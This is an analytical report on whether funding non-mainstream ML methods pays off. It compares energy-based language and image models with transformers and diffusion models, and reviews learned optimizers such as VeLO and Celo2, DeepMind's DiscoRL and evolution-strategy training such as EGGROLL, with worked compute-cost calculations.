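In one respect, this case favours spending more of a research budget on scaling. A funder who had tried the technique on the weak models of 2019 would probably have seen little improvement and dropped it. Spending more on that test would not have helped much, but larger pretraining runs later made it cheap and successful. According to Wen and colleagues, the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cost much less than pretraining its base model.

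But reinforcement learning is also a case of absorption. The researchers who developed it worked mostly on games and robots, and much of its eventual value depended on a kind of model that did not exist when they did most of that work. Testing reinforcement learning on its own could not have measured that value.

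## Energy-based models tested against standard language models

Since 2025, several groups have trained energy-based models on the same text as ordinary transformers and compared the two. At best, an energy-based model can reach a given error with less text. But it uses several times as much computation per token, and no one has so far reported a clear advantage at equal FLOP in a language experiment.

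### Scoring answers

An energy-based model gives each possible answer a single score, called the energy, which is low if the answer fits the question and high if it doesn't. The system then searches for the answer with the lowest energy, as LeCun, who has promoted the idea for decades, explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

A formula from physics turns energies into probabilities:

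p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here x is a whole text and E(x) is its energy. Z is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible text of the same length, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of T tokens, Z has V^T terms. For a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and a text of 256, as in one experiment described below, that is about 10^1,200 terms, far more than any computer could add up. Miranda (2026) points out in *Why Energy-Based Models?* that an ordinary language model also has a Z, but it sums over only the V possible tokens at each position. For the same text, that is about 13 million terms in total.

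Comparing two answers doesn't require Z, because it cancels out. If one answer has an energy of 1 and another an energy of 3, the first is exp(3 − 1) ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

Energy-based models are harder to train. If researchers only lower the energy of correct answers, the network can learn to give every answer an energy of zero. Contrastive training prevents this by also raising the energy of wrong answers, but a long text has too many possible wrong versions to cover them all. LeCun prefers methods that limit how many answers can have low energy at once. Standard language-model development already uses part of the energy-based approach. LeCun notes that laboratories train a similar scoring network, called a reward model, when they adjust language models to human preferences. They use it during training and not to search for answers.

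### One prediction, step by step

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, applied the idea to predicting the next token. Their model makes a prediction as follows:

1. It starts with a random guess, which is a list of numbers representing how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.
2. The network reads the context and the guess together and outputs an energy.
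3. Backpropagation finds how the energy would change if each number in the guess changed slightly. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
4. The program moves the guess a small step in the direction that lowers the energy: new guess = old guess − α × gradient, where α is the step size.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and uses the final guess as its prediction.
6. If more computation is available, it can run the search from several random starting points and keep the result with the lowest energy.

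Suppose the guess is a single number y, the energy is (y − 3)², the starting point is 0 and α is 0.25. The gradient at 0 is −6, so the first step moves y to 1.5 and lowers the energy from 9 to 2.25. The second moves y to 2.25 and lowers the energy to about 0.56.

During training, the program compares the final guess with the real next token and uses the error to adjust the network's parameters. The search already uses gradients, so training requires gradients of gradients, which are the main source of the extra computation.

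The energy-based model can take more steps on harder predictions. In Gladstone and colleagues' examples, the energy fell quickly for easy tokens such as "the", but stayed higher and didn't settle for harder ones such as "fox".

### Do a language model's errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument against ordinary language models is that they write one token at a time and cannot take a token back. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

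P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

In a worked example from Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), this probability halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1 percent, and about every 700 if e is 0.1 percent. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his slides. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

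The algebra is correct, but it requires the error rate to be constant, the errors to be independent, and every error to be permanent. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption".

The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 20 percent chance of recovering at each later token. Its chance of being on track levels off at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 percent, however long the answer is. Without recovery, that chance would fall to about 0.004 percent after 1,000 tokens. Models can recover in practice if, for example, a program checks each step of a proof and lets the model retry the steps that fail.

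*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the constant error rate, arguing that errors cluster at the 5 to 10 percent of tokens where the model makes an important choice. Clustering alone would not make long answers reliable. If all the errors fall on a tenth of the tokens and the average error rate is still 1 percent, each of those tokens has a 10 percent chance of error, and the chance of producing 1,000 tokens without an error is still only about 0.003 percent. But if errors do cluster, a model could avoid most of them by being more accurate at those few tokens.

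Experience has also counted against the argument. LeCun's 2024 slides list planning, mathematics and tool use among these models' weaknesses. Miranda notes that by 2026 language models routinely carried out long, multi-step tasks, although their architecture had not fundamentally changed. He hypothesizes that laboratories used more data, compute and later-stage training to reduce e until models could reliably finish tasks of the length people wanted.

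The experiments below can't settle the question, because their energy-based language models also write one token at a time, using energy to improve each token rather than to score a whole answer before committing to it. The experiments instead test whether a network learns language better if it learns to score predictions.

### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone and colleagues compared their model with a standard modern transformer recipe. The models had between 6 million and 708 million parameters, though the largest had about 800 million counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. Judging from the paper's batch sizes and step counts, the smallest model in the comparison across sizes trained on about 0.9 billion tokens and a 396-million-parameter model on about 6.9 billion. In a later run, the researchers trained a 49-million-parameter model on about 131 billion tokens.

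The energy-based model's error fell up to 35 percent faster than that of the standard language model. On text, this advantage appeared mainly when the researchers increased the amount of data or the batch size, which is the number of passages the model processes before each update. When they plotted error against computation, measured in FLOP, the energy-based model's rate was only slightly better.

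The difference comes from the compute needed for training. The gradients of gradients add about 4N FLOP per token to the usual 6N, where N is the number of parameters, for a total of 10N. The network also has to process a guess alongside every token of context, which doubles the total to 20N, or 3.3 times the usual amount. The main experiments used two search steps for each prediction, so training took about 6.7 times as many FLOP as for an ordinary transformer of the same size. To save compute at that size, the energy-based model would have to reach the same loss with less than 15 percent of the tokens.

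A model that improves faster can still have a higher error. In one comparison with the same training setup, the energy-based model did slightly worse on its training text, with a perplexity of 33.4 against 31.4 for the standard model. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. The energy-based model did better on three of four other tests, including school mathematics problems, where its perplexity was 43.3 against 49.6. This is some evidence that it handles unfamiliar text better, but the models were too small to solve many of the problems, so the test measured only how well they predicted the text.

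The other headline result is that extra thinking helped the energy-based model 29 percent more than it helped the transformer. Taking more search steps and choosing among several guesses reduced the energy-based model's perplexity by up to 29 percent on unfamiliar text. The transformer gained nothing, because running it again on the same token gives the same prediction. Current language models think longer by writing out their reasoning, but the models in this experiment were too small to benefit from that. The experiment therefore compares the new method with no extra thinking, rather than with the written reasoning that laboratories use.

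The 35 percent and 29 percent figures also come largely from different versions of the model. Many of the scaling experiments used a version designed for stable training, while the thinking experiments used one with added noise, varied step sizes and other changes that allowed longer searches to work. Gladstone and colleagues report that the thinking version improves at least as fast with scale but starts from a higher error. They could not get training to work with more than two or three search steps.

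### OpenEBFM

In October 2026, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released OpenEBFM, a set of larger energy-based language models with 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters, trained on up to 10 billion tokens. Their design separates search from prediction. The model starts with a random list of numbers, which acts as a kind of hidden thought, and adjusts the list in one step to lower its energy. The same network then reads the context and the adjusted list and predicts the next token in the usual way.

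When trained on the same number of tokens, these models had lower error than ordinary transformers on three large collections of web text. How much data they saved is less clear, because the paper's figures don't agree. It reports that models of three sizes needed 4.5, 3.5 and 5.1 billion tokens to match transformers trained on 7 billion, which would be savings of 2.5, 3.5 and 1.9 billion, but it gives the savings as 0.67, 1.49 and 2.24 billion.

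On either set of figures, the savings are probably too small to offset the extra computation. Pu and colleagues do not report how much computation the search adds to training. By Gladstone and colleagues' method of counting, a single search step would raise the compute per token to at least 3.3 times the transformer's, excluding the second pass that produces the prediction. Even with the largest saving, from 7 billion tokens to 3.5 billion, the energy-based model would still use about 1.7 times as much compute as the transformer.

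The paper includes a chart in which each curve holds FLOP constant and varies model size. Because the chart covers only energy-based models, it can help researchers choose the best size for such a model but can't show whether an ordinary transformer would do better with the same compute.

This table gives a rough comparison of models trained on DCLM, one of the three text collections, by their average accuracy on 19 question-answering tests.

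| Layers | Ordinary transformer | Energy-based model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36.1% | 36.9% |
| 20 | 39.3% | 42.3% |
| 26 | 39.8% | 44.7% |

The energy-based models' advantage grows with size, from 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points, which is what a scale-dependent gain would produce. But the models in each row did not use equal compute. Network width grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the computation per token in the layers grows with the cube of that number. A 20-layer transformer uses about 4.6 times as much computation per token as a 12-layer one, which is probably close to what the 12-layer energy-based model uses. The 20-layer transformer scores higher than that model, 39.3 to 36.9 percent, assuming both trained on the same number of tokens. The 20-layer energy-based model beats the 26-layer transformer, but it probably used more compute, because the 26-layer transformer uses only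 2.2 times as much per token as the 20-layer one.

The ordinary transformers may also have been a weak baseline. Going from 20 to 26 layers more than doubled their computation but raised their average score by only half a point, and on another of the text collections the larger model did slightly worse. The transformers' scores are nearly all multiples of 0.2 percent, which suggests they come from samples of 500 questions per test, while the energy-based models' scores appear to come from the full tests. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain an average gap of almost 5 points. Poor tuning of the transformers might explain it, as poor tuning of baselines did in many comparisons of optimizers.

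Greater data efficiency would still be valuable to a laboratory that had plenty of compute but was running out of good text. The right comparison would then be with other ways of using extra compute on the same text, such as training a larger transformer or making more passes through the data. Neither group tested its model against a transformer given the extra compute in this way.

### Image generation

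The best evidence for compute efficiency comes from image generation. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, trained an energy-based model called TEM to generate pictures of the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet. The usual competitors are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it over many steps. Researchers compare such models by their FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so a lower score is better.

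| Model | Training steps | Training FLOP | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion) | 7 million | 6.4 × 10^20 | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA (closely related to diffusion) | 4 million | 3.9 × 10^20 | 5.90 | 1.42 |
| TEM-XL (energy-based) | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 3.82 | not reported |

Each training step takes about 32 times as much compute for TEM as for DiT, mainly because TEM must run a 40-step search to generate the wrong pictures that it learns to give bad scores. But TEM needs 140 times fewer steps, so training it takes less than a quarter as much compute in total. TEM also uses about half as much compute as DiT to generate each picture.

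Part of the gain came from DINOv2, an existing vision model, rather than from the energy-based method. Lee and colleagues trained TEM to match DINOv2's internal features, which reduced the FID from 42.8 to 19.9 in a smaller version of TEM. SiT with REPA also learns from DINOv2, so it is the fairer comparison, and TEM used 2.7 times less compute than that model. The compute figures exclude the training of DINOv2.

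Comparing the models without guidance also favours TEM. Guidance is a standard technique that makes diffusion models' pictures more typical of the requested object, but it makes them somewhat less varied and doubles the computation per picture. Searching for longer has much the same effect in TEM. Increasing the search from the 40 steps used in training to 60 lowered TEM's FID from 7.63 to 3.82 but also made its pictures less varied. With mild guidance, DiT had an FID of 3.22 and more variety than TEM at 60 steps. TEM does save training compute, but the best guided models still make better pictures.

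The energy-based method also makes it easy to combine requests, because adding two energies gives a score for satisfying both. In a test where objects had to appear at particular positions, TEM placed two objects correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a diffusion method designed for such combinations. With three objects, the two methods were almost equal, at 27 and 26 percent.

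TEM uses contrastive training, which LeCun's slides advised researchers to abandon because it "scales very badly with dimension". Lee and colleagues made it work partly by compressing the pictures first. The method Gladstone and colleagues used for text had produced blurred pictures when many different images fitted the same caption. Even a funder who had correctly chosen energy-based models could easily have backed the wrong version for images.

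### Would the advantage last at frontier scale?

Gladstone and colleagues expect their model to be significantly better than a transformer at the scale of current leading models, with about 1,000 times the data and parameters of their experiments. This prediction is open to doubt because it extrapolates far beyond the small runs used to fit the slope. Their largest experiments used at most 10^21 FLOP, about one ten-thousandth of the figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The advantages of several optimizers shrank over a much smaller increase in scale, and a small difference in tuning can change a slope.

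The size of the slope matters because energy-based models use more compute per token. Suppose an energy-based model and a transformer of the same size have the same loss after 10 billion tokens, and the energy-based model's scaling exponent for data is 35 percent larger. If it uses 6.7 times as much compute per token, it breaks even on compute only when the transformer has trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Leading models already train on more than that, so the energy-based model would save compute at their scale. But if the exponent is only 20 percent larger, the transformer would have to train on about 870 trillion tokens, about 26 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The small experiments cannot reliably distinguish between these cases.

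Supporters can reply that the evidence stops at this scale because nobody has paid for a larger run. The limit of 10^21 FLOP is about 1,300 hours on a single A100 chip, or one week on eight. *NRGPT* (2025), another energy-based model, used at most 32 H100 chips. It would be unfair to treat a lack of money as evidence that the method fails.

Software is also an obstacle. Pu and colleagues explain that the standard tools for splitting one model across many chips don't yet handle gradients of gradients efficiently. Each of their models had to fit in the memory of a single H200 chip, so the largest has only about a billion parameters. A funder would have to pay engineers to remove this limit before paying for a much larger run.

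Converting pretrained language models into energy-based ones may be a cheaper way to test the idea, because the models would not have to learn language again. Miranda's group is trying this, but Gladstone and colleagues describe their own architecture as incompatible with existing models. If conversion works, the laboratories with the best pretrained models would probably absorb the approach, since they could use it first.

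Even a much larger test would be cheap by frontier standards. Magic's half-million-dollar run used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, some 200 times Gladstone and colleagues' limit. Suppose a convincing test of energy-based language models costs $2 million, including the engineering. Under the rule from the worked budget, the test is worthwhile for a laboratory with a $100 million budget if the chance of a tenfold gain is above about 0.9 percent. The gain would have to be tenfold after counting the extra computation, and the language results so far show little sign of that.

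Before a funder spends the $2 million, researchers could train well-tuned models of both kinds at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, choosing the best model size for each kind at each amount of compute. These runs would fit within the computing limits of the existing studies and would show whether the energy-based model's compute disadvantage is shrinking fast enough to justify the larger test.

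## Meta-learning: learning rules found by machines

People choose the learning rule for energy-based models, as they do for ordinary transformers. In meta-learning, a machine finds the rule. Researchers have used meta-learning to produce optimizers and a complete rule for reinforcement learning. The best learned optimizers now beat the hand-designed AdamW on language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but at that size they still lose to Muon, which is also hand-designed.

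### Two loops

Ordinary training is a single loop in which a fixed rule changes the model's parameters after each batch of data. Meta-learning puts a second loop around it. The inner loop trains a model with the current rule. The outer loop measures how well the trained model performs, changes the rule slightly and starts again.

Plain gradient descent changes the parameters θ like this, where g is the gradient and α is the step size:

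new θ = θ − α·g

A learned optimizer replaces α·g with the output of a small neural network U, which has parameters φ of its own:

new θ = θ − U(g; φ)

The inner loop changes θ and the outer loop changes φ.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 1, and its loss is θ². The gradient is 2θ, so each step with learning rate α multiplies θ by 1 − 2α. If α is 0.1, two inner steps reduce the loss to 0.41. The outer loop then tries values of α on either side. The loss is 0.45 when α is 0.09 and 0.37 when α is 0.11, so the outer loop raises α. Learned optimizers are often trained with evolution strategies, a more elaborate version of this trial and comparison. A learned optimizer has between a few hundred and more than a million numbers to adjust, and each trial requires training a neural network.

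The outer loop therefore takes a lot of compute, and a learned rule justifies that compute only if people can reuse it on models the outer loop never trained. Most of the field's difficulties come from this requirement.

### In-context learning

Large language models already do something similar. A model given a few examples of an unfamiliar task in its prompt can often do the next one correctly without any change to its parameters. Nottingham (2025), in *why don't we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?*, calls this in-context learning a special case of meta-learning. Pretraining acts as the outer loop and reading the prompt as the inner loop. GPT-3 gained this ability without being designed for it, because text often sets a pattern early on that helps to predict what follows, so training on prediction rewards a model for picking up patterns quickly.

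Defenders of scaling can therefore argue that pretraining already produces meta-learning, and that larger models are better at it. This may be why explicit meta-learning became less popular. One example is a 2017 method that trains a model's starting parameters so that it can learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. According to Nottingham, researchers moved away from the term "meta-learning" after GPT-3. Nottingham looked through the papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found mostly niche applications. Nottingham presumes that companies do the foundational work in private, but the lack of papers could also mean that hardly anyone is doing it.

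In-context learning is not a full substitute for explicit meta-learning, because the model loses what it learned when the prompt is gone and training costs as much as before. Nottingham wants to use explicit meta-learning to improve reinforcement learning, which makes poor use of experience. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a single pass-or-fail result at the end of a long attempt provides about one bit of information per 10,000 tokens, compared with 3 to 16 bits per token in pretraining. With a better learning rule, a model might learn more from each attempt.

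### VeLO: a large investment

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to learn an optimizer, VeLO, that would work on almost any neural network without tuning. They ran the outer loop for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs), using about 4,000 TPU-months in total. The inner loop trained a wide range of mostly small networks to completion. VeLO received the gradients, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and it set the direction and size of every change to the network's weights.

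VeLO beat Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, on all 83 small test tasks, even when Adam's learning rate was tuned. On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to match VeLO.

VeLO's advantage disappeared in models with more than about 500 million parameters (600 million, according to later work). It fell behind on a vision model with 650 million parameters. A language model with 8 billion parameters trained unstably with VeLO and did worse than one trained with an untuned hand-designed optimizer, even though the VeLO run used four times as much data per step. Only a few of the tasks VeLO was trained on had used models with even 25 million parameters, 5 percent of the 500-million limit. VeLO also did worse in runs of more than about 200,000 steps.

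*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers on four larger tasks. Although the hand-designed optimizers were left at their default settings, VeLO had the lowest average training loss on only one task. VeLO also needed tuning. Users must specify the expected number of training steps, and on two of the tasks, changing that number by a quarter determined whether VeLO reached the target training loss.

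It would have been hard for VeLO to save as much compute as its training used. That training took four thousand TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours, while each of the 83 small tasks takes less than an hour on one chip. Even if VeLO saved a full hour on each model, people would have to train nearly three million such models with it to make up the difference, though fewer if it also spared them some tuning runs. Savings would have mattered most on very large models, but VeLO did not work on those.

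### Celo2 and ELO: cheaper and better

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, February 2026) reported a learned optimizer whose outer loop took 4.5 GPU-hours. VeLO's outer loop had taken roughly 650,000 times as many chip-hours. Celo2's inner loop trained tiny networks to classify 8×8-pixel images. The resulting optimizer still trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably and reached a lower loss than either VeLO or tuned AdamW.

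Celo2's main design change was to stop the learned network from setting the step size. Celo2 divides each proposed update by its root-mean-square size (the square root of the average squared entry), so updates of (3, 4) and (3,000, 4,000) both become about (0.85, 1.13). The user then sets the step size, as with AdamW, so an unfamiliar model can't cause a wildly large step. An earlier version, Celo, learned its own schedule of step sizes, and Moudgil and colleagues blame that schedule for Celo's failure on large models.

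They also tested the parts separately on a language model with 30 million parameters. Dividing by the size of the update lowered the loss from 3.961 to 3.812. Randomly rescaling the tiny networks' parameters in the outer loop, which exposes the optimizer to more varied gradients, had a larger effect, as the loss was 4.417 without it. VeLO's outer loop had also varied its tasks artificially, so the rescaling is unlikely to be the only reason Celo2 worked on large models and VeLO did not. The tests at 30 million parameters can't show directly which change mattered most at 1.3 billion.

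Celo2 solves an easier problem than VeLO because people do the tuning. In the language tests, Moudgil and colleagues searched over seven learning rates and three settings for weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step.

Celo2 also borrows hand-designed parts, which may account for much of its success. It uses AdamW for some parameters and takes from Muon the step that evens out each update. In one test on a model with 124 million parameters, a variant of Celo2 differed from Muon only in feeding that step the output of its learned network instead of a running average of gradients. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the final losses were nearly equal, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. At the scaling exponent and loss floor that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, that difference corresponds to less than half a percent of the compute, and it could easily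 be chance.

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, July 2026) kept Celo2's design and improved the outer loop. Outer loops normally start every inner run with a new random network, so they spend much of their time on early training, which the optimizer soon learns to handle well. The new method, ELO, saves the network at the point where its loss was lowest and restarts from there 80 percent of the time. This trains the optimizer more on the later stages, where learned optimizers tend to fail. Early on, the learned rule also imitates an existing optimizer, Muon, and then gradually takes over.

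The outer loop took about 6.4 hours on one H100 chip. The resulting optimizer beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still beat AdamW and the original Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones do. They expect a larger and more varied outer loop to help. VeLO's results are a reason to doubt this, although VeLO lacked the design changes that made Celo2 stable.

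### DiscoRL: a learned rule for reinforcement learning

A learned optimizer decides how to use a gradient, but people still decide what the gradient should measure. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, had a machine work out that part for reinforcement learning. They published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. It works as follows:

1. Many agents each play a game. An agent's network outputs a probability for each action, along with some extra predictions that have no assigned meaning.
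2. A shared network, the meta-network, reads a short stretch of play, including the rewards, and outputs targets for the action probabilities and the predictions.
3. Each agent adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The outer loop backpropagates through a series of these adjustments to find how a change in the meta-network would have raised the agents' scores, and makes that change.

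The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its first targets are useless. Designers of reinforcement learning algorithms usually specify what an agent should predict, such as its total future reward, but DiscoRL's agents developed their own predictions. Some of these spiked shortly before a large reward, according to Xu's *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper.

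The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. Xu gives its Atari score as 13.86, higher than any earlier published rule's. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is human performance. It doesn't show that the rule is generally useful, because the outer loop had used the same games.

Disco57's results on unfamiliar games are better evidence. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, without the specially designed rewards that people often add. Oh and colleagues report that the rule also works for agents with many more parameters than those used to discover it, where VeLO failed.

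More varied games produced a better rule. The second version, Disco103, was discovered using ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks as well as Atari. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter, a survival game that was not used to discover either version. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had derived an earlier rule from much simpler tasks, such as moving around a grid.

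Discovering Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores, and discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores. The larger run used about 170 core-months, or roughly 4 percent of VeLO's total if one core counts as one TPU. Xu notes that the best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, the equivalent of only three standard full-length experiments. A human team could easily use more than that to develop an algorithm by trial and error.

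A small independent test was less favourable. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used Disco103 to train agents that read a list of numbers instead of the screen. Disco103 did worse than DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015, on four of six tasks and better on two. This shows that the rule isn't best everywhere, but the agents were much smaller than DeepMind's and had far less practice, so the test is weak evidence about DiscoRL at full size.

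Gaspard also ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure on 16 randomly generated games, using about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games but lost to DQN on 25 of them. The test showed that discovery works on a small budget, but not whether a larger budget would produce a competitive rule.

Xu points out that people still designed the agents' networks, the general form of the updates and the outer loop. The strongest results also come from games where the agent picks from a fixed list of actions. It is unclear how well a learning rule found by machines would work for training language models to reason.

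### Comparing ways to find a rule

VeLO, Celo2 and DiscoRL all represent the learning rule as a neural network, but rules can be represented in other ways. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several options on parts of reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Method | Extra trials needed | Ease of understanding the rule | Main weakness |
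|---|---|---|---|
| Train a neural network as the rule | Many | Poor | Slow and expensive |
| Train a second network to copy the first | None | Poor | Cannot rescue a bad rule |
| Fit a formula to the network | None | Medium | Fails when the rule has many inputs |
| Ask a language model to write rules as code | Few | Good | Needs a good rule to start from |

The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, needed only tens of trials, whereas an evolutionary search had evaluated 30,000 candidates to find the optimizer Lion. The language model's rules often worked best on unfamiliar tasks when there were few inputs and their meaning was clear. But they tended to stay close to the starting point, and one of the best was almost the same as Adam. When Goldie and colleagues offered about 20 inputs, only a trained network, not the language model, could make good use of them.

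Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once, so luck may have affected the rankings. The language model they used dates from early 2025, and current models are much stronger. If the newer models can generate rules that differ more from known ones, scaling will have made this kind of meta-learning easy. Otherwise, the models will be more useful for refining the current approach than for replacing it.

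### Was meta-learning short of money?

VeLO counts against the view that neglected directions mainly lack funds. Moudgil and colleagues put its compute at about ten times that of GPT-3, yet learned optimizers have seen little practical use. Little more than three years later, a small academic group did better with an outer loop that cost a few dollars to run. The field had lacked a design that generalized to large models, and VeLO's huge outer loop did not produce one. A funder would have been wrong to conclude from VeLO's failure that no learned optimizer could work, and also wrong to pay for a larger VeLO.

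Developing Celo2 took far more than the 4.5 GPU-hours spent learning its rule. Moudgil and colleagues started from a small optimizer network that Metz and others had published in 2022, and ran many experiments to choose the final design. Testing the rule also took more compute than learning it. By the usual formula, one run of the 1.3-billion-parameter model took about 10^20 FLOP, more than ten times what a GPU like theirs could perform in 4.5 hours.

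Even so, such projects are cheap for a large laboratory. Suppose one costs $200,000, mostly in salaries, and could yield an optimizer that cuts compute by a factor of 1.1. Under the rule from the worked budget, a laboratory with $100 million to spend should fund it if the chance of success is above about 2 percent. The case for exploration here depends on tests being cheap, because the likely gain is small. Learned optimizers have so far roughly matched Muon at best, and Muon's advantage over AdamW is modest.

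No frontier model is publicly known to have been trained with a learned optimizer or a rule like DiscoRL's. Huang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most practitioners still use hand-designed optimizers. Laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so this is weak evidence of their private practice, but Muon's win at 1.3 billion parameters would be reason enough not to switch. If a learned optimizer did perform better, laboratories would adopt it quickly, because Celo2 can replace AdamW with a one-line code change.

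DiscoRL is a better candidate for more funding, since its rule improved as DeepMind added games and compute. The obvious next step is to discover a rule for training language models on problems with checkable answers. Every outer-loop trial would then involve training language models, so researchers would want to use small ones to limit the cost. But reinforcement learning does little for weak models, so a test on small models could fail even if the method would work on large ones.

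## Evolution as a way to train and to search

Meta-learning often uses evolution to adjust a learning rule. Researchers also use evolution directly to train networks without backpropagation, by changing the parameters at random and moving towards the changes that score well. Separately, they use it to search for better programs, architectures or algorithms, while gradient descent trains any networks involved. Evolution has matched standard methods of training language models only on models that gradient descent had already pretrained. It has done better at search, where its best recent results come from systems in which a language model proposes the changes.

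### Training by trial and score

Evolution strategies date from the 1960s. A version that researchers now use on language models repeats four steps:

1. Make N copies of the network and add random noise to every parameter of each copy. The noise in copy i is σ·ε_i, where ε_i is a list of random numbers and σ sets the size of the noise.
2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Convert each score to Z_i, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average.
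4. Move the original network by the average of the random lists, weighted by Z_i:

new θ = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Z_i·ε_i

Here θ is the list of parameters and α is the step size.

Suppose a network has two parameters, and only the first affects the score. One copy adds 1 to both parameters and scores 0.6, and another subtracts 1 from both and scores 0.4. Their values of Z are 1 and −1, so the weighted average is 1 for both parameters. The first parameter moves in the right direction, but the second moves just as far even though it has no effect on the score.

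Using more copies cancels out more of these accidents, but a large network has billions of parameters in which they can happen. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the score changes linearly with the parameters. The useful part of each step has an average length of α, while the accidental part has a length of about α·√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the accidental part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part.

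Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) explain in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that keeping the noise constant as a network grows requires the number of random trials to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Each trial also takes more compute in a larger network, so the compute for each step grows with the square of the network's size. Backpropagation avoids this problem because it finds the effect of every parameter at once, using about twice the compute needed to make a prediction.

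### EGGROLL

Evolution strategies also use chips inefficiently. A layer's parameters form a large table, and every copy of the network needs its own table of random numbers, so the chip spends most of its time moving numbers instead of calculating. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved this problem with EGGROLL, a method that produces the noise for a table by multiplying one column of random numbers by one row. For a table with 8,192 rows and columns, that takes about 16,000 random numbers instead of 67 million. The copies can also share the main multiplication, so each adds only a small correction.

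EGGROLL trains billion-parameter models about a hundred times as fast as ordinary evolution strategies when the population is large. This speedup is not measured against backpropagation. EGGROLL runs at up to 91 percent of the speed of using the model only to make predictions.

The simpler noise reduces accuracy very little. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that for a table 4,096 numbers wide, it makes the estimated step only 0.098 percent noisier than unrestricted noise does. But even with unrestricted noise, the estimate from each trial has a variance about 17 million times the squared length of the gradient. EGGROLL does not reduce that variance, so although each trial takes much less computation, a large network still needs just as many trials.

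Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a small language model, with populations of up to 1,048,576 copies on a single GPU. An influential 2017 study of evolution strategies used at most 1,440. The model has about 4.9 million parameters by the paper's formula. It is a recurrent network that stores all its numbers as integers and has no separate activation functions, so ordinary backpropagation does not suit it. Its test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer with the same number of layers and width. Bits per byte is the pretraining loss in base-2 logarithms, averaged over bytes of text instead of tokens.

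This comparison doesn't show that evolution can compete with current pretraining. The transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, without AdamW or a similar optimizer, and transformers usually train poorly that way. Both models also trained on only 16 passages of text per step, although the largest EGGROLL run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. That much extra compute could have been used to train a bigger transformer or to train it on more text. Both losses are also high. For comparison, the file-compression program gzip reduces a standard sample of Wikipedia to about 2.9 bits per byte, though the experiment used different text.

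Sarkar and colleagues present the result as evidence that extra compute can make up for limited data. But as with energy-based models, nobody gave the transformer the extra compute on the same text.

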